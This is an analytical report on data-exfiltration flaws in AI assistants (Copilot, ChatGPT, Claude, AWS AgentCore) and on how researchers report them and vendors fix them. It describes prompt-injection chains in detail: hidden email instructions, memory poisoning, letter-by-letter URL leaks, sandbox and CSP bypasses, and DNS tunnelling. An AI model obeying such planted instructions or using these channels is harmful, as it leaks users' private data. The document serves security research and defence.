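The confidential data was in the address of the image or link. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the employee did not have to open the document in the generated-file chain, so closing the chat as soon as something looked odd would not have helped. The code-interpreter chain contradicted Microsoft's promise, in its documentation, that the sandbox had no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

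Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers. Cato said it knew of no affected customers, but in the subheading of Faisal's article this becomes a stronger statement by Microsoft that there were none. Like Ravia and Varonis, Faisal and Antipov report that Microsoft fixed the flaws without saying which components it changed. Outsiders therefore have to infer what was repaired from the flaws the next team still finds. After a year, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

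### ChatGPT

#### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that works through many sources by itself. The victim had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on their emails. One email contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed. It collected personal details such as a name and address from other emails, added them to a web address and opened it. Nothing had to appear on the victim's screen, because the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers.

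OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering the addresses it received. The agent could still open a link from an email, but it could not add data to the address. Radware's ZombieAgent, published in January 2026, got around this by supplying a set of prewritten addresses, one for each letter and digit. The agent opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. To send the surname Ortiz, for example, it would open five addresses. None of the five contains anything private, so a filter that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. Radware also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which let the leak continue in later conversations.

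OpenAI's next, stricter fix let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if a public index already listed the page or the user had typed the address into the chat. The agent can therefore no longer open unlisted pages that a colleague emails, such as a draft or a private booking form. Attackers may still be able to get around this rule, since anyone who got a few dozen pages into the index could in principle spell out stolen data through the order in which the agent opens them.

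#### Lockdown Mode

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outbound network requests so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. Check Point Research bypassed it through HTML previews, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

ChatGPT displays a preview in a sandboxed frame, a page within the page that is not allowed to contact outside sites without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted the function that opens new windows, but the frame still had permission to open them. Check Point's code created another frame inside the preview and used that frame's copy of the function, which ChatGPT had not intercepted, to open a window without the preview's restrictions. Lockdown Mode did not stop the window's requests.

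An attacker could deliver the code through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. In the desktop application, the code could then send out chat messages without the user clicking anything. The attacker also controlled what the new window displayed and could use it to offer a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

#### The shared-link takeover

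A month later, the security firm Parameter found a different flaw in the same preview feature. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how opening an ordinary shared ChatGPT conversation could give an attacker control of the victim's account. In the most stable version of the attack, the victim also had to click the Preview button once. Parameter later got the preview to open automatically.

The preview's frame worked as designed and could not read the ChatGPT page around it, but browsers let frames send each other messages. The shared conversation also contained an interactive graph, which loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who had sent them, and these messages could include web code. The preview sent a message containing code, which MathLive inserted into the main page. The code then created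 a new, unrestricted frame that the browser treated as part of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's CSP still blocked scripts written directly into the page. But it allowed scripts from YouTube, and a YouTube service would echo text from a request in a form that the browser ran as code. The attacker's script could then do whatever the signed-in user could do on the site. In Parameter's test, it listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared and sent a small part of it to the researchers' server. Parameter ran the test between separate accounts and reported no real-world use, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

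OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October by making both current versions of its web interface reject the messages. It paid Parameter $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered a bit low for such a serious flaw. The attack did not require the victim's model to read or obey anything, so even a complete fix for prompt injection would not have prevented it.

### Why a blocked attack comes back

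Many of these defences, including later repairs, blocked one form of request but left others available. Microsoft's link filter missed links written in a different notation. When OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, Radware supplied complete ones instead. ChatGPT intercepted one copy of a window-opening function, but the preview still had permission to open windows.

The Bing relay shows how long a leak path can stay open. It was available to web pages showing Copilot's answers in 2025, and Varonis used it in the attack it published in June 2026. That summer, Cato reported a similar channel to Microsoft that needed no click. Microsoft may well have closed other parts of SearchLeak, such as the prompt in the web address. That would have stopped the published attack, but an email could still supply the instructions and Bing could still carry the data.

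Varonis recommends that operators review every site on a CSP list for features that fetch addresses supplied by users. It also recommends that filters clean an answer as the browser displays it, before the browser can send any request. Both measures cover far more than blocking one image address. But the review goes out of date whenever an approved site adds a feature, and Copilot's approved list includes many Microsoft sites.

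Vendors have good reasons to start with a narrow repair. Engineers can release it quickly with little risk of breaking something else, and it stops people who copy a published attack. A broader repair, such as removing Bing from Copilot's list, could leave blank spaces wherever an answer legitimately shows an image from a Bing search. Starting narrow becomes a problem if the vendor then closes the case and leaves the broader path for later.

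OpenAI's October repair rejected the messages that let a preview push untrusted web code into the trusted main page. This was better than removing YouTube from the list of permitted scripts, which would have broken Parameter's demonstration. As The Hacker News points out, a preview would still have been able to push code into the main page, and an attacker would only have needed another way to run it. The repair did not make previews safe in general. Check Point's window trick, fixed a month earlier, had used a different weakness in the same component.

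New features can also create new ways for data to leak. When Copilot became able to save finished documents, data could leave by a route that no filter on its chat window could cover. Faisal makes the same point about Copilot's ability to display images and run code. A vendor therefore has to check for new leaks with every release, including releases by teams that don't think of their product as part of the AI assistant. MathLive's keyboard, for example, was meant to help people type formulas.

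### Removing a condition, and what it costs

A more lasting fix removes one of the three conditions for a leak: text from outsiders, access to private data, or a way to send data out. Removing any of them also takes away something customers want from the assistant.

If an assistant ignored all mail from outside the organisation, the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak would never have reached the model. But the assistant also could not summarise a supplier's quotation, sort customer complaints or find the date in an invitation from another company. The protection would also be incomplete, because employees forward outside emails to one another and save attachments in shared folders, and an attack can start from a document, as ChatMate did.

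An assistant could instead lose access to private data whenever outside text is present. Ravia argues for this type of rule, under which an email from outside must not be able to draw on information from inside, and calls a breach an "LLM scope violation". Under this rule, the purchasing manager's assistant could summarise the packaging quotation, but it could not compare the price with her budget memo in the same conversation. She would have to compare them herself or approve the access. The platform would also have to track where each passage came from, even after the model had rewritten it. People who received frequent approval requests would learn to click without reading.

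Blocking the routes through which data can leak is much less disruptive for some users than for others. Someone who uses an assistant to review internal contracts can do without outside images and live web pages, but an assistant used to research new suppliers would lose most of its value without them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts such features to reduce leaks, but it is optional, presumably because most users would rather keep them.

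Check Point's bypass shows that a stated restriction on outbound requests has to be enforced in every component that can make them. Programmers are still more likely to achieve this than to teach a model to recognise every deceptive email. A tester can check whether a chat window can contact an outside server, then repeat the check after each release and expect the same result. Testers can't expect that consistency when they check whether a model will fall for a particular message.

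### The case for layered defences

Vendors can reply that no single defence has to be perfect, because an attacker has to defeat every layer and each additional layer makes success less likely. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse most malicious instructions and on a separate check to catch outgoing data. Microsoft protected Copilot with a classifier, a link filter and a CSP.

If four independent layers each stop nine attacks in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets through, provided the attacker doesn't learn how to get around them. But Aim found a notation that Copilot's link filter did not recognise and a Teams service that the CSP allowed, so neither layer stopped an email that used both. If an attacker finds such gaps in three of the four layers, one email in ten succeeds. Sending it to ten employees then gives about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

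Attackers can use their own accounts to search for gaps, so no victim will notice the failed attempts. The search is also getting easier, because attackers can automate it with AI agents. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts.

The Copilot attacks support part of the vendors' case. Varonis writes that SearchLeak needed every link in its chain, so Microsoft could stop it by repairing any one of them. Layered defenses give a vendor several places to make emergency repairs, and they keep out attackers with little skill or patience. Even an unreliable layer can help. Copilot unpacked Rubrik's disguised code and declined to run it. A real attacker would have lost that attempt and might have left a trace for Microsoft to investigate.

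The vendors' case would also be stronger if few attacks had succeeded in practice, but the evidence for that is weak. Cato and Parameter knew of no real victims, but outside researchers can't inspect the vendors' logs, and customers can't see requests sent from the vendors' servers. Microsoft's confirmation about EchoLeak is stronger evidence because Microsoft has the logs, though Ravia does not say how Microsoft checked.

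The extra layers have not visibly made attacks harder for a capable team. EchoLeak needed no click in 2025, and neither did ReLeak in 2026, which had three separate ways to get data out. This comparison is biased because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom count the ones that fail. Vendors could correct for this by giving a skilled team that knows the defences a fixed number of hours to adapt its attacks, then publishing how often data got out before and after each repair.

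## Reporting a flaw: authorisation, evidence, deadlines and publication

Outside researchers found most of the leaks described so far, usually by attacking a vendor's live service. Many countries make it a crime to access someone else's computer without permission, so a researcher needs to know what the vendor allows before testing. The vendor's rules also affect what the researcher can use as proof and when they can publish.

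### Permission to test

A researcher can attack a copy of a program on her own computer without touching anyone else's property. Running the same experiment on a live hosted service may count as unauthorised access, and a mistake could expose or delete another tenant's files.

In July 2026, the security company Hacktron tested both a downloaded copy of Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's help forum, and the live forum itself. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) write that they first gave Claude Opus 4.8 the copy and asked it to look for flaws in an image-processing library. This step carried very little legal risk. They then used what they found to run code on the live forum, which Discourse hosts for OpenAI, and they needed permission for that.

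Vendors usually give permission through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test within stated rules. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for vendors, offers standard wording that treats good-faith research as authorised and protects it from such action. This wording may also help distinguish a researcher's test from a data breach under some privacy laws.

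In the July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour to researchers who tested only the listed systems and used only their own accounts. Anyone who came across other people's data had to stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. Reports had to be unconditional, and OpenAI denied protection to researchers who used threats to get a response. OpenAI did not count running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox as a flaw, because the sandbox is meant to run code.

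Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This gives them limited guidance, because whether a test is lawful often depends on whether Anthropic authorised it. Anthropic also invites questions before testing, and anyone planning an unusual test should ask and keep the written answer.

Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that leak sensitive data or make an assistant act against its user, while researchers report jailbreaks through the feedback tools inside the products. Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts. Microsoft's rules for testing its online services also forbid access to other people's data. Researchers may prove that a server will run commands, but they may not then explore it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers attack many of the resources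 they rent, but not the infrastructure underneath. It takes reports about its own services through HackerOne.

A safe harbour binds only the vendor that offers it. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors or other countries.

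A vendor cannot authorise an attack on another company's systems. This matters more for AI assistants than for most software because they connect to so many outside services. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and OpenAI requires anyone testing its agents' connections through the protocol to follow the third parties' terms of service. A researcher who wants to show that an assistant leaks the contents of a mailbox should read the mail provider's rules too.

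### Evidence

The safest proof of a flaw uses the researcher's own accounts and invented data. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) did this when it showed that data could leave the code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock's AgentCore. It set up its own instance, filled the connected storage with fake customer records, access keys and revenue figures, and extracted them through DNS lookups. To demonstrate a leak between tenants, the researcher can open two accounts and use one to access the other's data.

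Planted data also makes better evidence. A model can invent a convincing password or customer record, and OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded reports in which the model only pretended to reveal secrets. If a planted random string arrives at an outside server, the model can't plausibly have invented it.

Deciding when the proof is sufficient is harder. BeyondTrust first showed only that a lookup from the sandbox reached an outside server. AWS reproduced this within three days but asked for a full demonstration, with two-way communication and a remote shell. BeyondTrust delivered it seven weeks after its first report. The extra work was fairly safe because BeyondTrust was using its own instance and data. A researcher who would have to enter someone else's account to meet such a request should instead ask the vendor for a test account or written permission.

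#### Repeated trials

A prompt injection that works once may fail on the next attempt, and vendors change their models without telling users. The researcher should therefore start each trial in a new conversation with memory turned off, and record the time and the exact model version, if the platform shows it. The researcher should also count every attempt, including refusals.

Small numbers of trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack works in 12 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. So 20 trials are too few to establish whether the attack meets the 50% threshold of OpenAI's safety bounty. With 60 successes in 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. When the researcher tests a repair, an attack that fails 20 times in a row could still succeed in as many as 14% of attempts.

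A report is more useful if it measures how often the model follows a hidden instruction separately from how often the data then gets out. If the model follows the instruction in 7 of 20 trials, and the planted string reaches the outside server all seven times, the report should give both figures. A vendor that sees only "35%" may treat the problem as an occasional model error and miss that the network let the data out every time the model followed the instruction.

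#### What to put in the report

When OpenAI reports flaws to other vendors, under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it describes the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the problem. A report about a hosted AI platform needs some further details, because the vendor's engineers have to find the test in their logs and repeat it on a model that may have changed:

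- the product, subscription type, settings and connected accounts, with the model version
- the time of each test in UTC, and the account and conversation identifiers
- the steps in order, with the prompts and files used
- the planted data and a record of where it arrived
- the number of attempts and successes, for the model and the leak path separately
- what the victim has to do, such as open a link or connect a mailbox
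- anything the researcher touched that belonged to someone else, and what happened to the copies
- other products that may have the same flaw, and any date on which the researcher hopes to publish

The report should go through the vendor's private channel, since dozens of people can read an ordinary support ticket and could misuse a working attack described in it.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron's researchers uploaded a malicious image to OpenAI's forum, exploiting the flawed library to gain administrative control of the forum. People could sign in there with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in the sign-in system let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in. Some employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code.

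The researchers controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July and submitted a report to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00. That afternoon they entered employees' accounts and used one employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository. They added this to their report, contacted friends at OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, about 14 hours after the first submission.

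rootxharsh and colleagues say they chose the pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. It was a restrained choice in some ways. A pull request changes nothing until someone accepts it, and OpenAI could verify it instantly. It also left little room to argue that the flaw was theoretical. OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September, but added that it had explicitly excluded the forum from its bounty programme and that the money recognised only the flaw on OpenAI's side.

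Hacktron went too far under OpenAI's 2024 rules. It attacked an excluded system and, after it had already filed a report, used other people's accounts. It could have proved the sign-in flaw by signing in to the forum with its own ChatGPT account and taking over that account. OpenAI could then have worked out what an employee's account could reach. Even this test would have required Hacktron to attack Discourse's server, which OpenAI had no power to permit.

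The best argument for Hacktron is that vendors sometimes discount a flaw until they see its worst consequence, as AWS's request to BeyondTrust suggests. But Hacktron gave OpenAI only a few hours on a Saturday morning to respond before it went further. The employees whose accounts the researchers entered had not consented, so the good outcome also depended on the researchers' honesty.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

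In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

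Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records, but not users' conversations, source code or model weights. It said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes, via the Washington Post, an Anthropic statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

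Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the terms of its bounty programme by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it followed best practice and kept access to data to an absolute minimum (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). It says it also notified the makers of the flawed software. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

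Stamos's view supports the finding, but whether Cathedral behaved properly depends on records that neither side has published. Anthropic's logs should show which files the agents opened, and Cathedral's should show its instructions to the agents and what they did. An agent left to explore for hours may open far more than its operator intended, so a promise of minimal access means little without a complete log. A careful tester would limit the agent to named systems, make it stop at the first sign of real personal data, and attach the log to the report.

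Both companies also have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security to government agencies, so a quick break-in at a famous laboratory is good advertising. Yildirim notes that one of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if readers think the intrusion was minor and the intruder broke the rules. However, its charge of incomplete disclosure is specific enough to check, and an independent reviewer with both sets of logs could probably resolve it quickly.

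### Deadlines

A researcher who has reported a flaw must decide how long to wait before publishing. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days. Since 2022, it has set shorter limits when an earlier patch proved incomplete.

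The AgentCore flaw shows how much the choice matters. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025.

| Policy | Deadline | Expiry for the AgentCore flaw | State of the repair that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 16 October 2025 | BeyondTrust had not yet sent the full demonstration |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 November 2025 | AWS had released a fix and withdrawn it |
| ZDI | 120 days | 30 December 2025 | AWS had decided a week earlier not to fix it |

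BeyondTrust published on 16 March 2026, after 196 days. AWS closed the leak a month later.

Vendors prefer to control the publication date themselves. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI asked researchers to keep findings confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In a later policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks researchers not to disclose the flaw while it works on a fix, and discusses publication once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it confirms in writing. Researchers who accept such terms and also announce a fixed deadline may be unable to keep both promises. They should raise the conflict before testing, since they could lose the safe harbour by breaking the confidentiality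 rule.

#### When only the vendor can patch

A shorter deadline makes sense for a hosted platform. Customers have nothing to install, so Project Zero's extra 30 days serve little purpose. A vendor can also repair its own servers quickly, as OpenAI did with the sign-in flaw. Until a flaw is made public, customers go on uploading contracts and medical records to a service that leaks, and they can't protect themselves because they don't know about it. Public pressure may also matter. AWS had declined to repair AgentCore and reversed that decision only after BeyondTrust published, although one case can't show how often this happens.

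This dependence on the vendor is also the main argument for waiting longer to publish. Customers can't patch the flaw themselves, so if the details come out early, their only defence may be to stop using the product. A hurried fix can also disrupt every customer at once, and AWS withdrew its first fix because of unspecified "other factors". OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends open-ended timelines for flaws that OpenAI reports to others, on the grounds that AI will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. That argument is persuasive for a volunteer who maintains a free library and suddenly receives 50 reports, but much weaker for a large company that sells the affected service and has engineers on call.

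Publishing a flaw before it is fixed is much more useful if customers can act on the information. AgentCore's customers could switch to a network mode that gave them control over DNS, so publication helped them even before AWS acted. ChatGPT users had no equivalent setting for the DNS leak that Check Point Research found.

Researchers can also publish a warning before the technical details. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, along with the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical information. For a hosted platform, the notice could also name the feature to switch off. Withholding the details for up to 90 days would then be reasonable in most cases, with a short extension if the vendor can show that a repair is in progress. However, attackers can use the notice to work out where to look, and a narrow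 feature may leave them only a few places to search.

### Publication

A published account should list the affected features and settings, the dates when the flaw was exploitable, and any trace it might have left in logs customers can see, so that they can work out whether it affected them. It should also include enough technical detail for other researchers to check the finding and look for variants. Neither group needs real people's data or a vendor's internal links. Hacktron, for example, removed the link to its pull request when OpenAI asked.

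#### Working code for an open flaw

BeyondTrust released its attack code while AgentCore could still leak data. By then it had given AWS more than six months, and AWS had said publicly that the service was operating as expected. The code let sceptical customers check for themselves how isolated the "sandbox" was. DNS tunnelling is also an old technique, so a skilled attacker could have written a similar tool without much trouble.

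But customers could have checked the sandbox by sending one harmless lookup to a server they controlled and seeing whether it arrived, without a remote-control tool. BeyondTrust could have published that check with its explanation and held back the rest until AWS fixed the flaw or other researchers confirmed the finding. The full tool mostly saved time for less skilled attackers, who had a month to use it.

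BeyondTrust also noted that others could adapt the method to other sandboxes that don't restrict DNS. ChatGPT's had been one, and OpenAI finished closing that leak only 24 days before the code came out.

#### One flaw, many vendors

Hacktron's forum attack relied on libheif, a library that reads a common photo format. The researchers have since traced the library to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building websites. The library's developers had fixed the vulnerable code the previous year without documenting the security problem, so the fix protected only people who took the newest version. The version of Linux that Discourse used never received it.

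When several vendors share a flawed component, the researcher should normally go first to whoever maintains it, then give the affected vendors a common publication date. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help, since one person can't easily negotiate with 20 companies. If one vendor publishes early, it exposes the customers of the others. Hacktron reported to OpenAI and Discourse on the same day. Discourse had a fix ready within two days and published an advisory on the third, because people who run their own copies of the forum had to rebuild them. Hacktron published its full account in September.

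Reports of prompt injections are harder to coordinate because no shared library contains the fault. The same hidden paragraph may work on several companies' models, which have different tools and filters, so the researcher has to test each product separately, under its own rules, and send a separate report. Confidentiality terms can make this harder, though Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities.

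### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Security programmes handle reports of a missing permission check better than reports of a model that reveals private data in one conversation out of five. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues addressed this gap in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by proposing a standard report form for flaws in general-purpose AI and rules of conduct for researchers. The form has fields for the system version, the time of the flaw and the policy it violates. They also wanted developers to open broad disclosure programmes that give researchers legal protection, and a shared system to pass each report to every company it may concern.

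The second proposal has made the most visible progress. In 2026 HackerOne introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor alongside its older one for security research. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect people who study flaws in AI systems, including unintended behaviour that affects security. This helps researchers who make a model misbehave without bypassing any access control, since they may not be doing "security research" as older policies define it. Vendors still have to adopt the wording. The HackerOne record for Anthropic's former disclosure programme, which has closed to new reports, lists the standard safe harbour, but the field for the AI one is empty.

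OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, also moves in this direction, but its 50% threshold and exclusion of jailbreaks make it narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts work on jailbreaks, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy may be sensible for a method of extracting dangerous instructions, but it limits what other developers can learn.

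The proposal to share reports between companies faces the same obstacle, because vendors want confidentiality until they have a fix and may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. A common form would at least spare researchers from rewriting the same evidence for each company.

### Rewards

Rewards match severity poorly. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for high-impact flaws. Hacktron received $6,500, the top of the ordinary range in OpenAI's 2024 rules, for an exploit chain that reached OpenAI's internal code. Parameter received $5,000 for the shared-link account takeover, and AWS sent BeyondTrust's researcher a $100 gift card.

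Some of the difference is due to the rules more than the damage. OpenAI paid Hacktron only for the sign-in flaw. A vendor has good reason not to reward attacks on systems it excluded, because doing so would make the exclusion meaningless.

Low payments probably don't deter security companies, which earn more from the publicity than from the bounty. They may deter independent researchers, who can't spend weeks on a complex attack for the price of a laptop. Publicity also encourages researchers to go further than they need to in proving a flaw. A pull request in OpenAI's main repository makes a much better story than the takeover of a test account, though both demonstrate the same sign-in flaw. Vendors could counter this by promising to investigate the worst plausible consequence themselves and to base the bounty on it, so that researchers lose no money by stopping early.

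## How the vendor classifies and fixes a report

A vendor that receives a report has to reproduce the behaviour, classify it, score its severity, contain the danger, fix the fault, retest the fix and search its logs for earlier use of the fault. Classification has the largest effect on what happens next, because a report marked "intended" or "out of scope" may never reach an engineer who could fix it. Amazon Web Services wrote a fix for the leak in AgentCore, withdrew it, said the service worked as expected, and later fixed the leak. Anthropic closed a report about Claude's sandbox within an hour and accepted it five days later.

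### Reproducing the behaviour

Engineers can reproduce a network leak fairly easily, because they can run the code in the sandbox without involving a model. AWS had no trouble reproducing BeyondTrust's first AgentCore report.

Prompt injections do not always work reliably. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack on Claude that worked at the first attempt, then failed for some time because the model refused the instructions. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, eventually got it working again. An Anthropic engineer who tried it a few times in between might have marked the report as impossible to reproduce. It is safer for the vendor to run the hostile code by hand. If data gets out, the vulnerability is real, and the model's refusals only affect how often an attacker can exploit it.

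AWS's request for a remote shell was less necessary. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), BeyondTrust had already pointed out in the first report that DNS lookups could support a full two-way channel. AWS's engineers could have confirmed that themselves, and the leak stayed open while BeyondTrust built the demonstration. But AWS acknowledged the impact two days after receiving the demonstration and had a fix in production ten days later. A working shell may have persuaded managers who would have dismissed a single lookup.

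### Security flaw or model behaviour

Vendors sort reports into roughly four classes:

| Class | What the vendor believes | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | The platform let someone cross a boundary that it should enforce | The vendor repairs the platform |
| Model behaviour | The model did something it should have refused | A safety team adjusts training or filters |
| Intended function | The service did what its designers wanted | The vendor clarifies the documentation or does nothing |
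| Customer misconfiguration | The customer granted too much access or chose the wrong setting | The vendor gives advice and sometimes changes the defaults |

Rehberger's report fell between the first two. Anthropic had recently let Claude's sandbox contact a short list of outside domains so it could install software. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but the list also included Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Hidden instructions in a document could therefore make Claude use an attacker's key to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. In Rehberger's demonstration, the file contained the user's most recent conversation.

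Rehberger reported a data-exfiltration flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, explaining that it considered the problem a model safety issue. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reversed the decision after Rehberger published his findings. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data-exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup".

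The first decision was wrong but understandable. Claude had followed instructions in a hostile document, and a better-trained model might have refused. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties, and advised users to monitor it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. But a safety team can only make the model refuse more often. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the signed-in user's account, a change that network engineers would need to make.

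A triage team can avoid this mistake by asking whether ordinary code could have stopped the data from leaving even if the model had fully obeyed the attacker. If so, the platform has a security flaw, even if the model also made a mistake. Figures in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* support this approach. On one benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model aren't enough on their own.

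#### What Anthropic changed

Some accepted reports were not fixed quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, and two days later PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload path worked in Cowork. PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a Word document, and Cowork sent a loan estimate with partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it.

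TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic then confirmed plans to change Cowork's virtual machine and how it used the API. By May, the company had added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying that machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October.

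Anthropic put the proxy on the user's side because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork upload from any other customer's. It also now treats each entry on a list of permitted domains as permission to use every function available at that address, whereas it previously treated the list as a set of safe destinations. Anthropic describes this fix for Cowork but does not say whether the claude.ai sandbox, where Rehberger found the flaw, received the same protection.

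### AgentCore and the promise of isolation

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents that AWS customers build. It has three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access, VPC mode places it in the customer's own private network, and Sandbox mode is for customers who want isolation without building a network. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

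On 17 November 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported the same leak through name lookups that BeyondTrust had found. AWS told BeyondTrust the same day that it had withdrawn the first fix.

| Date | BeyondTrust's report | Unit 42's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak | |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it | |
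| 20 October | BeyondTrust sends the remote shell | |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces it and acknowledges the impact | |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix | |
| 17 November | AWS says it has rolled the fix back and is working on a "more robust solution" | Unit 42 reports the leak and other findings |
| 14 December | | AWS asks for more details |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation instead | |
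| 28 January 2026 | | AWS explains its position and promises internal changes |
| 14 February | | AWS changes the defaults of its metadata service |
| 16 March | BeyondTrust publishes | |
| 7 April | | Unit 42 publishes |
| 15 April | AWS closes the leak | |

#### Why the sandbox needed DNS

While examining the virtual machine that runs the code, Unit 42 found a web address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage service. This explained why the machine could do lookups, since it has to look up S3's address before sending logs there. The researchers looked up an AWS name, which worked as they expected, and then google.com, which also worked.

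Customers also wanted isolated code to read their spreadsheets from S3 and save its results there. BeyondTrust describes this access as a key customer requirement when AWS built the interpreter. AWS therefore couldn't simply switch off DNS. It said publicly that it had enabled DNS resolution so that S3 operations would succeed.

The sandbox had to resolve some domain names to reach S3, but not google.com or a domain that an attacker had recently registered. Amazon controls S3's domains, so a resolver limited to them would not forward queries to an outsider's name server. AWS could therefore preserve both isolation and access to storage, and it imposed a similar restriction in April.

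It is unclear what "other factors" made AWS withdraw the November fix. Some customers' programs may have looked up other names and crashed when the lookups failed, even if they never needed to connect to those addresses. That would justify withdrawing a hurried fix, but not abandoning the search for a better one.

### The dispute over intended function

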